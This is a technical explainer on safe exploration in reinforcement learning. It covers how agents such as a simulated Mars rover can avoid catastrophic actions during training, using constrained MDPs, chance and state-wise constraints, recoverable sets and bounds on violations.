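# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: keeping every visited state safe during training

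## Reinforcement learning and the danger of learning by trial

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing what follows. Such a program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions may break a machine, injure a person or destroy data. Researchers look for methods that keep the program within safety limits during training as well as afterward. Much of the work concerns robots, since one bad action can destroy the robot and end the experiment.

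### A rover on unknown ground

A common test case is a rover on Mars. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, simulated one on real terrain data from an orbiting camera. Communication with Mars is delayed by 16.6 minutes, and at top speed the rover covers about 20 metres before new instructions reach it, so it has to judge the ground ahead by itself. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used a finer map of the same region, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. Their rover starts on fairly level ground. One corner of the map has a hill too steep to climb, and another has a crater that the rover can enter but never leave. The rover does not know the heights beforehand, and if it attempts a slope steeper than 30°, it fails and may be damaged.

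The slope limit is a modelling choice. Turchetta and colleagues set their safety threshold at 25° to leave a margin, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) used the same threshold in its version of the test. For the same vehicle, Moldovan and Abbeel allowed climbs of up to 5° and descents of up to 45°.

The rover is the *agent*, the part that makes decisions. Its *state* is its situation, here the square it occupies. In each state it picks an *action*: up, down, left or right. The *transition* is the resulting move to a new state, which may be certain or depend on chance, as when wheels slip. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task, in this example one point for every new square it maps. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means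 that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier route.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training usually runs in *episodes*. The agent follows its policy for a number of steps, then starts again from an initial state, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the new data. Training therefore produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, and the agent acts on every one of them.

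To compare policies, the algorithm needs to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. It does so with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead counts as 7.29. The *value* of a state s under a policy π is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

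Here r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes. Many algorithms also estimate the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and favor the action with the highest estimate.

### Exploration

At the start of training these estimates are guesses. A rover that always took the action with the highest estimate might keep going back and forth among a few squares to the east and never learn that the west has more to map. It has to try actions that currently look worse, which is called exploration.

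The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, makes the agent take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action it currently estimates to be best. Another, R-max, treats every action the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it earned the largest possible reward, so the agent tries it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) pointed out that neither method includes anything to steer the agent away from danger. R-max may be the worse of the two for the rover, because the rover has the least data about the inside of the crater and so expects the most reward there. The paper raised a similar worry about more refined strategies that follow one exploratory plan over many steps, because a coherent bad plan can do more damage than a few random moves.

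Moldovan and Abbeel traced the problem to the standard guarantees for exploration algorithms, which assume an *ergodic* environment, one in which some policy leads from any state to any other. An agent in such an environment can recover from any mistake and loses only time. The assumption fails when a rover can get stuck in a crater or a helicopter can crash. In their simulation, which covered an area of 2 by 1 kilometres and ran for over 15,000 time steps, the ordinary explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. It also learned less, scoring 3,214 for the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, against 7,680 for a rover restricted to policies that kept a 98% chance of returning to its starting point. Turchetta and colleagues similarly found that a randomly moving rover attempted an unsafe action after a little exploring. Caution therefore need not slow learning, since an agent that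 makes a permanent mistake may be unable to learn anything further.

People seem to explore safely without much thought. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts it just off the ground, sets it down, and repeats this a few times before going a little higher. The pilot always keeps it low enough that switching off the motor ends in a safe landing.

### Why a penalty comes too late

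An obvious remedy is to subtract points for harm. If the rover loses 100 points whenever it falls, surely it will learn not to fall. It will, but only by falling. A penalty changes behaviour after the agent has received it and after the loss has spread back through the value estimates to the decision that caused it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how this goes. After each step from s to s′ it applies the update

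$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

in which the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

A rover is on the rim of the crater, one step above a square of loose gravel. The gravel is a *dead end*, a state that breaks no rule yet but from which no action can keep the rover from sliding to the bottom. All estimates start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The fall carries a penalty of 100, and there is no other reward nearby. A simulator puts the rover back on the rim after each fall.

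On the first trip the rover steps onto the gravel, tries one of its four actions and falls. The estimate for that action drops from 0 to −50, but the other three are still 0. The update for stepping off the rim uses the highest estimate on the gravel, so the estimate for that step also stays at 0. The rover comes back and tries the other three actions, one per trip, and falls each time. On the fifth trip all four estimates are −50, so the estimate for stepping off the rim drops to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−50) = −22.5. By then the rover is already on the gravel, and it falls a fifth time. From the sixth trip on it stays on the rim, as long as it follows its estimates. If it still explores with ε = 0.1, it steps onto the gravel on about one in forty decisions at that spot.

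Raising the penalty to a million points would not prevent any of the five falls, because the agent would still receive it only after falling. A better algorithm can prevent some of them. One that stores and reuses past steps would not need the fifth trip, and a neural network may apply what it learned on one slope to others that look similar. With any of these changes, the first fall still happens unless the agent starts with some information about slopes, and a real rover would not get a second trip.

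García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. They found the same weakness in methods designed to handle risk. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, for example, estimates the probability that a policy ends in an error state and weighs it against the expected reward. To learn this estimate, the agent has to repeatedly reach error states, which in the survey's examples are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. Methods that use a learned measure of risk to direct exploration have the same problem, because they guide the agent well only once the measure is accurate.

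Penalties have a second defect, which persists even when the agent has learned everything correctly. The agent maximises an expected total, so it will risk a loss if the expected gain is larger. Suppose a short cut along the rim carries a 1% chance of a fall. With a penalty of 100 points for falling, the risk takes one point off the total on average, and a rover that gains two points by the short cut will take it. The designer can raise the penalty, but if it is high enough, the rover will avoid any movement on uncertain ground and stay where it is. García and Fernández report a similar problem in the extreme case, in which the algorithm rates each action by that action's worst outcome so far. When this rule was tested in a simulated world with a cliff, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

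For this reason, many methods record harm separately from reward, as a number called the *cost*, and limit it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that this separation also stops an agent from accepting harm in exchange for a high reward. It does not prevent the first fall, because an agent that must incur costs to discover them is in the same position as one that must incur penalties.

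### A safe result and a safe training run

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean two different requirements. One is that the final policy is safe, so the rover does not fall once training is over. The other is that every policy the algorithm produces is safe, including the early ones based on almost no information. A rover that fell a thousand times in training and now drives perfectly meets only the first requirement. A rover that never leaves its starting square meets both but maps nothing, so a useful method must also give the agent a way to learn.

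Wendl and colleagues distinguish performance, which can be poor while the agent learns, from safety, which must hold in every episode from first to last. The reward the agent gives up while learning is called *regret*. Safety can be defined as a requirement on average over an episode or at every single step, and different definitions lead to quite different methods.

Researchers have often failed to distinguish safety during learning from the safety of the final policy. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Their 2015 review found that most methods that change what the agent optimises are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during learning. Competitions also encouraged this focus, as in the 2009 contest for learning to hover a helicopter, which ranked entrants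 by their performance after the learning phase.

That is enough for some purposes. In a simulator, a fall wastes only a moment of computing time, and the program puts the rover back. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about Atari games, where the worst that can happen is a lower score. An agent that trains entirely in such a setting, and stops learning before anyone uses it, needs only the first guarantee.

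The second guarantee becomes necessary once the agent learns on a system where nobody can undo its mistakes. The usual examples are physical plants and robots, such as industrial control systems, power grids, and helicopters that can hit the ground or damage property. The same risk exists on a live computer system. An agent that learns by trial on a working server may delete records that have no copy or send a message to a customer, and restarting the program reverses neither action. By contrast, Amodei and colleagues describe a quadcopter that can experiment freely because it flies high enough for a human or another policy to have ample time to rescue it.

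Amodei and colleagues favour doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but they expect that some real-world exploration will always remain, because no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly. An agent can use simulation to learn roughly what danger looks like and then explore the real world more cautiously, though that second stage is still a safe exploration problem.

### The survey of 2015 and the agenda of 2016

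When García and Fernández wrote their survey, there was a good deal of work on risk in reinforcement learning but no agreed way to classify it, so they sorted it into two branches. Methods in the first change the optimisation criterion, for instance by maximising the worst outcome, subtracting a measure of risk from the expected reward, or imposing constraints. Methods in the second keep the criterion and change how the agent explores, using either a measure of risk or outside knowledge in the form of initial estimates, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning. García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap, since a new criterion also alters which actions the agent tries. The division is useful because it separates the choice of objective from the choice of which actions to allow during learning.

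The survey also warns that convenient measures of risk, such as variance and worst-case total reward, can miss danger. It repeats an example from Geibel and Wysotzki, a small grid with two goals and some error states. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in an unintended direction, and entering an error state ends the episode without a penalty. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as it can has no more variance in its total reward than one that heads for the goals, and all policies have the same worst-case total. An algorithm that uses either measure therefore cannot distinguish the two policies by risk.

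Amodei and colleagues wrote for researchers concerned about accidents with increasingly capable AI systems. They made safe exploration one of the five problems on their agenda and called it arguably the most studied of them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces the subject with their example of a household robot that tries out quicker ways to mop but must not put the mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues offered no new algorithm, but they argued that hard-coded safeguards don't scale to complex tasks. Engineers often hard-code a response to danger, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in so many ways that nobody is likely to write a rule for each,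 so it needs a general method for anticipating danger.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six lines of research: risk-sensitive criteria, demonstrations, exploration in simulation, exploration within bounds known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy, and human oversight. It expresses doubts about human oversight because an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for a person to check. The paper also calls for a broad set of test environments in which careless agents come to harm but the dangers are regular enough for a clever agent to predict. It suggests that Mars rover simulations already offer this to some extent, but warns that an agent trained on one kind of catastrophe might learn its quirks and little about danger in general.

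## What it means to be safe at every step of training

A safety requirement has to specify what it limits and which of the agent's actions it covers. A limit on the final policy's average cost allows many crashes during training, while a limit that applies at every step of training allows none.

### A budget for average cost

The most common requirement comes from the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It adds to the Markov decision process a cost function c, which gives each step a cost, and a budget d. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Among all policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected reward. The condition on a policy π is

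$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

and a problem with several kinds of harm can have a separate cost and budget for each.

This is the most widely adopted constraint in the field, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing algorithms. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute its popularity to its similarity to the reward objective. Costs add up over time as rewards do, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, maximise the result with standard methods, and adjust the multiple until the policy stays within the budget.

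The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the average cost. Suppose the budget is 1 per episode, without discounting. A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode meets the budget, and so does a policy that produces 99 harmless episodes and one with a cost of 100. If a cost of 1 stands for a scratched robot and 100 for a wrecked one, a hundred scratched robots and one wreck are equally acceptable under this constraint. Raising the cost of a wreck to 10,000 would still allow one in every 10,000 episodes.

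Discounting further weakens the constraint on harm that occurs late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same cost at the start. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with a discount but report the undiscounted total for each episode, so their evaluation avoids this problem.

### The probability of any violation

If a single violation is already too many, the designer can limit its probability instead. A *joint chance constraint* requires that the agent enter the set of unsafe states at any time up to step H with a probability of at most ξ:

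$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H \,\right] \le \xi$$

A limit on the chance of a violation is stricter when it covers a longer period. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step, and training takes ten million steps. The expected number of violations is ten, and if the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without any is about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of no violation, the probability per step must be about one in a billion. Ten million steps is modest for simulated training. Tomilin and colleagues trained their agents for 500 million steps, which would require a probability of about one in fifty billion per step for the same 99% chance. A limit per episode also lets violations accumulate. If each of 10,000 training episodes has a 1% chance of a violation, about 100 will contain one.

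These constraints are hard to optimise directly because whether a violation occurs depends on the entire path. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods use approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the expected number of violations, which fits into a CMDP because it is a sum over steps. This approximation is conservative because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is the expected number. A policy with an expected 0.01 violations per episode therefore has at most a 1% chance of any. However, a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. A policy that enters unsafe states in 1% of episodes and stays there for 1,000 steps averages ten violations per episode.

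### A limit at every step

Many physical limits apply at every moment. A data centre must not overheat today because it ran cool yesterday. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express such requirements as a *state-wise* CMDP, in which every transition has to satisfy

$$C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w_i \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every cost } i$$

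where w_i is the limit for one step. Their example is a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One early release breaks it, however careful the robot was before.

Some papers use a weaker version that limits only the expected cost at each step. The expectation averages over episodes, so a robot could drop the glass at step 50 in one episode out of a hundred and have an expected cost of just 0.01 at that step. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) needed safety in all visited states for applications such as cooling systems and robots. They therefore considered constrained policy optimization unsuitable, because it keeps policies within a budget only in expectation.

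Wachi and colleagues compared seven formulations and proved which ones can be rewritten as which others. Their main tool is to track how much of the cost limit remains. Suppose the total cost of an episode, without discounting, may never exceed 3. The limit for the first step is then 3. If that step has a cost of 1, the limit for the second step is 2. If the second step has a cost of 2, the limit is 0 for the rest of the episode. A limit on the total is therefore equivalent to a per-step limit that changes with the cost so far, so a method that can enforce a changing per-step limit with certainty can also enforce a limit on the total with certainty. Wachi and colleagues prove a corresponding result for limits on average cost, with per-step limits that depend on the policy's expected cost so far.

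With a budget of zero, the different requirements coincide. If every violation has a positive cost and nothing else has any, the expected total can be zero only if the probability of a violation at any step is zero. Any positive budget separates them again:

| Requirement | Condition | What a policy may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | Expected total at most d | Cause a disaster in a few episodes if the rest are harmless |
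| Total cost with certainty | Total at most d in every episode | Use up the whole budget in one step |
| Probability of any violation | At most ξ over the period | Cause unlimited harm in a fraction ξ of cases |
| State-wise constraint | At most w at every step | Incur a cost of w at every step, with no limit on the total |

Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring constraints to hold with certainty usually makes policies safer but lowers their reward.

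### Which policies and which actions

Each of these limits can apply only to the final policy, which Zhao and colleagues call safety after convergence, or to every policy in training, which they call safety during training. Methods that aim only for safety after convergence can search freely and often learn efficiently, but may pass through many unsafe policies first. Methods that are safe during training stay within a smaller set of policies they can certify as safe. This requires prior knowledge and makes exploration more cautious.

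Even when every intermediate policy is safe, the agent can reach an unsafe state if its actions differ from those the policy prescribes. Many algorithms add random noise to the policy's actions to explore. A policy may keep a robot 10 centimetres from the edge of a ledge, but noise that sometimes moves the robot 15 centimetres can push it off. In the rover example, ε-greedy exploration kept sending the rover onto the gravel even after the value estimates favoured staying on the rim. The strictest requirement therefore covers every action the agent takes, including the noise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend judging training safety on all of the agent's experience during training and warn against using only separate test runs, which typically omit the noise.

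Published results often concern the weakest combination, average cost under the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes stays below 25. By that standard, the PPOLag algorithm was safe on every task at the two harder difficulty levels. This average excludes earlier training, which they report separately.

In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, most methods that constrain average or total cost aim for safety after convergence, while those that guarantee safety during training typically use per-step limits. Exceptions include DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that guarantees an average-cost constraint is met during training. One likely reason is that an agent with a suitable model can check a per-step limit before it acts, but needs many episodes to estimate an average.

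### Dead ends and the recoverable set

A state-wise constraint refers only to the current step, but an agent has to plan ahead to satisfy it. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s on a road too narrow for it to turn. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, full braking only reduces its speed to 10 m/s before it hits the wall two seconds later. At 30 metres the car is in a dead end, because it has not hit anything and its cost is still zero, but no action can prevent the crash.

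The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. For the car, with x as the distance to the wall and v as the speed, these are the states with x > v²/10. A map of safe positions would not be enough, because safety also depends on speed. At 30 metres, the car can stop in time from 15 m/s but not from 20 m/s. An agent that must never violate a constraint has to stay in the recoverable set at all times, because outside it a violation is certain or has already happened.

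Some actions are unsafe even from states inside the set. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the car can stop if it brakes at once. If it keeps its speed for another half second, it covers 10 metres and reaches a dead end at 35 metres, where it can no longer stop in time. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) therefore defines a *feasible zone* as a set of state–action pairs with two properties. Every state in the zone satisfies the constraints, and every action in it leads to a state for which the zone also contains an action, so the agent always has a permitted next action. The union of all feasible zones is itself a feasible zone, and the largest one.

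A learning agent does not know its environment exactly, so Yang and colleagues define these zones under an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each action. Every state in that set must lie in the zone, however unlikely it is. If the agent knows only that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 5 m/s², it must assume it could need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With 45 metres left, the car may be able to stop in time, but the agent cannot prove it and must avoid that state until it has learned more about the brakes. An agent with no information could prove almost nothing, and Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration nearly impossible in that case.

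They also assume that an episode runs until the task is finished. Without this assumption, an agent could drive into a dead end and rely on the episode ending before the crash. If a simulator stops the car one second after it passes the 30-metre mark, the log shows no violation, although a real car would hit the wall a second later.

The requirement is difficult to meet because the controller must look ahead. If it acts ten times a second, the car at 20 m/s takes 40 steps to stop, so the controller must anticipate danger at least that early. Dalal and colleagues concede that safety in every state throughout training may be intractable in general, because some actions have effects long afterwards. They consider only physical systems that can be corrected within one or a few steps, and they leave some slack in the limits to allow for inertia.

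### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to get home. Their agent is unsure how its environment works and holds a *belief* β, a probability distribution over possible transition rules P. It explores under an outbound policy π_o until someone recalls it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy brings the agent back to its home state s₀ with a probability of at least δ:

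$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\,\mathbb{P}^{P}_{\pi_r}\left(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\right)\right] \ge \delta$$

The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, or after 1,000 steps on average in the Mars simulation. The designer chooses δ, the required probability of safety, because requiring certainty is too restrictive in most environments, where some unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. On the Martian terrain, no exploration was possible at δ = 1.

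They considered simpler definitions and found counterexamples to each. One definition, which forbids unsafe states and actions, fails because risk can accumulate over repeated visits, so a state can't always be labeled safe or unsafe by itself. If a slope carries a 1% chance of a fatal slip, one crossing is 99% safe, but a policy that crosses it a hundred times has only about a 37% chance of surviving.

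The definition requires a single return policy that works with probability δ under the agent's whole belief about which world it is in. A weaker definition would require only that a way back exist in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back from a valley is either the upper path or the lower one, with equal probability, and the wrong path leads into a pit. The valley would meet the weaker definition because each possible world has a safe way back, but the agent does not know which path is safe.

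Planning with average transition probabilities is a simplification that can make unsafe actions look safe. Suppose there is an even chance that the rover can always climb a certain slope or never climb it. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a rover that keeps trying will almost certainly get up, but in reality a rover that fails once will fail every time. When Moldovan and Abbeel used the averaged model in their Mars experiment with δ = 0.98, the rover did as badly as one with no safety constraint.

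Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist under their full definition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast on large problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. They build an environment in which the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three doors, one for each alternative, and a door opens only if its alternative is true. The agent considers every combination of values equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one combination opens a door in every stage, so deciding whether the agent has any chance of a safe return also solves the 3SAT problem.

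Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this difficulty by enforcing a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty wherever the transitions are uncertain, and they prove that the result never overstates the chance of return. The algorithm first finds the best return policy and then solves a CMDP for the exploration policy. Because the condition is stricter, the agent may reject trips that are safe. In one small grid, the return path was blocked for one of five possible heights of an unseen square, a risk of 20%, but the method's estimate was 40%. On the Mars terrain, planning each step took about 5.9 seconds at a safety level of δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint. Lower safety levels allowed much more exploration. The reduction in uncertainty about the terrain was 1.6 times as large at δ = 0.90 as at 0.98, and 4.7 times as large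 at 0.70.

Ray and colleagues object that in many settings the ability to return has little to do with safety, because requiring it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A delivery robot, for example, cannot take back a parcel it has handed over. Being able to return also differs from being in the recoverable set. A rover that drives into a gentle valley with no way out cannot return, but it is in the recoverable set if it can stay there forever without breaking a constraint. Nor does the ability to return rule out damage, since a rover can run over an instrument and then drive home. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, which would cover this kind of damage if the designers know in advance what to exclude.

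### Counting violations during training

The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues point out, does not measure how safely an agent explored. Some early papers compared plots of cost over time by eye. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training, an approach that Ray and colleagues endorse. This total suits cases where every violation does lasting harm. In *HalfCheetah*, a simulated running task with a speed limit, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports violations in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes for its own method and far more for its competitors, regardless of how safe their final policies were. An agent can keep its total low by hardly moving, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) plots reward against the cumulative number of violations.

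Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks, by the *cost rate*, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. They report it alongside the reward and the cost of the final policy. The cost rate makes training runs of different lengths easier to compare, but it can hide early violations. If an agent commits 1,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 by ten million steps, although the damage is the same. Such early bursts are common. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) lowers the cost rate by starting with a small budget and adjusting it during training, but describes an initial burst of violations as inevitable with its approach, which uses no model of the environment.

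Neither the total nor the cost rate shows whether violations come singly or in long runs. A cooling system that exceeds its temperature limit for one second a hundred separate times has the same total as one that exceeds it for a hundred seconds straight, but only the long breach might ruin the servers. A more recent measure, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, distinguishes the two by using the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. It suits harm that builds up over time, but it can't distinguish a collision that does all its damage in one step from a harmless one-step breach, because the longest run is 1 in both cases.

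Observing no violations also doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If an agent completes a million independent steps without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at the usual 95% confidence level. To confirm by testing alone that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the agent would have to complete about three billion steps without a violation.

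## Why safety from the first step requires prior knowledge

A test run can show how often an agent breaks a constraint, but only after the agent has acted. To avoid violations from the first step, the agent must know something about an action before trying it, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a rover exploring a plateau has tried every action except driving down a ramp at the northern edge. If the ramp is solid, it leads to a valley worth 100 points, but if it is unstable, it collapses and destroys the rover. The two cases are otherwise identical, and the rover's instruments give the same readings from the top in both.

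Until the rover drives onto the ramp, it receives the same data whether the ramp is solid or unstable, so it behaves the same way. Let q be the probability that it tries the ramp at some point in training. The rover then violates the safety constraint with probability q if the ramp is unstable, and misses the valley with probability 1 − q if the ramp is solid. If the designer accepts at most a 1% risk of losing the rover, it has at least a 99% chance of missing the valley even when the ramp is solid. A better algorithm cannot improve this tradeoff, because it can only change q. With ε-greedy exploration, q approaches 1 as long as the rover keeps returning to the edge.

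This rover at least knows that the plateau is safe, so it can stay there. Without that knowledge, it cannot guarantee that its first step is safe. Suppose it has two actions, one of them fatal, and doesn't know which. If it picks the left one with probability p, it dies with probability p when the left one is fatal and 1 − p when the right one is, so in at least one of these cases its chance of dying is at least a half. Staying still is also an action, and it could be fatal if the ground is giving way. Dalal and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent that starts with a random policy and no prior knowledge cannot ensure that it satisfies per-state constraints early in training.

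The argument rules out a guarantee that covers both ramps, but not one for a restricted class of environments. If an engineer has checked that the ramp will bear the rover's weight, the unstable case is excluded and the rover can drive down. The class can also stay large if there is some warning of danger. If every unstable ramp shows cracks, the rover can tell the two cases apart by inspecting the ramp before driving onto it. The rover may need little prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book, where it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers to see which is safer.

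### Limiting the total violation

An agent that cannot avoid every violation may still be able to limit the total. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove such a limit for an agent that knows of no safe actions. Their environment has S states and A actions, and training consists of episodes of H steps, T steps in all. Every state has a fixed cost between 0 and 1, which the agent can measure only by going there, and each measurement contains noise. A state is unsafe if its cost c exceeds a threshold τ, and the total violation is

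$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{c(s_t) - \tau,\, 0\}$$

so a safe step never offsets an unsafe one. Xiong and colleagues also assume that some policy avoids unsafe states altogether, and that each episode starts again from the same initial state, however badly the last one went.

The SUCBVI algorithm begins by treating every state as safe. It subtracts a margin from each state's average measured cost and marks the state as unsafe only if the result is above the threshold. The margin shrinks with more visits. The algorithm also records where each action has led and works backwards from the marked states to find dead ends. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated value. This approach is optimistic about safety, whereas a pessimistic agent with no known safe action would have to reject every action.

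With high probability, the total violation is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The square root comes from the noise. If the agent has visited a state n times and still not marked it, the state's cost can exceed the threshold by at most about 1/√n, and these amounts add up to √(ST) over all visits and states. The other term comes from surprises. When an action leads somewhere it has never led before, the plan for that episode may fail, which adds at most H. There are at most S²AH surprises, one for each combination of state, action, next state and step.

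As T grows, the average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but early in training the bound is too loose to be useful. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 50 steps, the surprise term alone is 100 million. Each step can add at most 1 to the total violation, so for the first two million episodes the bound is at least as large as the maximum possible total. The total in an actual run may be much lower.

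Xiong and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that keeps its regret low in every environment must, in some environment, have an expected violation of the order of √(ST). In their proof, the agent walks down a branching path to one of many end states and stays there for the rest of the episode. One end state is safe but gives no reward. The others give a reward of one per step and have costs slightly above the threshold, except that in some environments one of them is exactly at the threshold and therefore safe. An agent that always chooses the unrewarded state never violates the constraint, but it gets no reward even where a safe rewarded state exists. Because its observations are noisy, the agent can only find that state by repeatedly visiting states that may be unsafe, as in the ramp problem, though the harm here is small rather than fatal.

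C adds up the sizes of violations, so it can stay small even when violations are frequent. In the hardest environment in the proof, the agent can be expected to spend a fixed share of its steps in unsafe states, and C grows slowly only because each violation is tiny. A designer might accept this for a server that runs a fraction of a degree too warm, but not for a rover near a crater.

### A finite number of failures

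Other researchers seek a final policy that is safe with certainty, while limiting the harm the agent does as it learns that policy. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, started with bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few machines and its situation never changes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extended the approach to Markov decision processes.

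In the strictest version of the bandit problem, a machine is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage. The learner discards each machine the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe machine and no machine causes damage twice. If an unsafe machine causes damage in 1% of uses, the learner needs 100 uses on average to discover that it is unsafe. If two of ten machines are unsafe at this rate, a learner that chooses evenly among the remaining machines needs 500 rounds on average to find the first and another 900 to find the second, and damage occurs twice in the process.

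In a Markov decision process, damage may come several steps after the decision that caused it. The learner therefore keeps a *barrier function* B(s, a), which is 0 for every state–action pair at the start and drops to −∞ once the pair proves unsafe. After each transition from s to s′, with d = 1 for damage and d = 0 otherwise, it applies the update

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

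Since log 0 is −∞, one damaging event marks a state-action pair permanently. A pair is also marked if it leads to a state where every action is already marked. At the crater from the opening section, four falls would mark the four actions on the gravel. The learner would then mark the step off the rim the next time it tested that step. This would not take a fifth fall, because this learner tests single transitions and doesn't have to continue from the gravel.

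Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1)$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay before damage can show, and ρ is a lower bound on every transition probability that is not zero. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 5 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 144,000 samples. The damage is far smaller, since each of the 400 pairs can cause it only once. Learning a near-optimal policy requires more samples because the learner has to estimate values accurately, whereas one bad outcome is enough to condemn an action.

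These results require an agent that survives each failure and can sample any state–action pair at will. An agent in a simulator can do both, but a single rover on Mars can do neither. The agent also receives no signal when it has found the last unsafe pair, so it needs prior knowledge, in the form of a value for ρ, to judge how long to continue.

The designer may also tolerate a small probability of damage. One failure then doesn't prove that a machine is unsafe, so the learner has to use the machine repeatedly. To lower the chance of discarding a safe machine by mistake, the learner must use the unsafe ones more often.

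### Optimal in every environment

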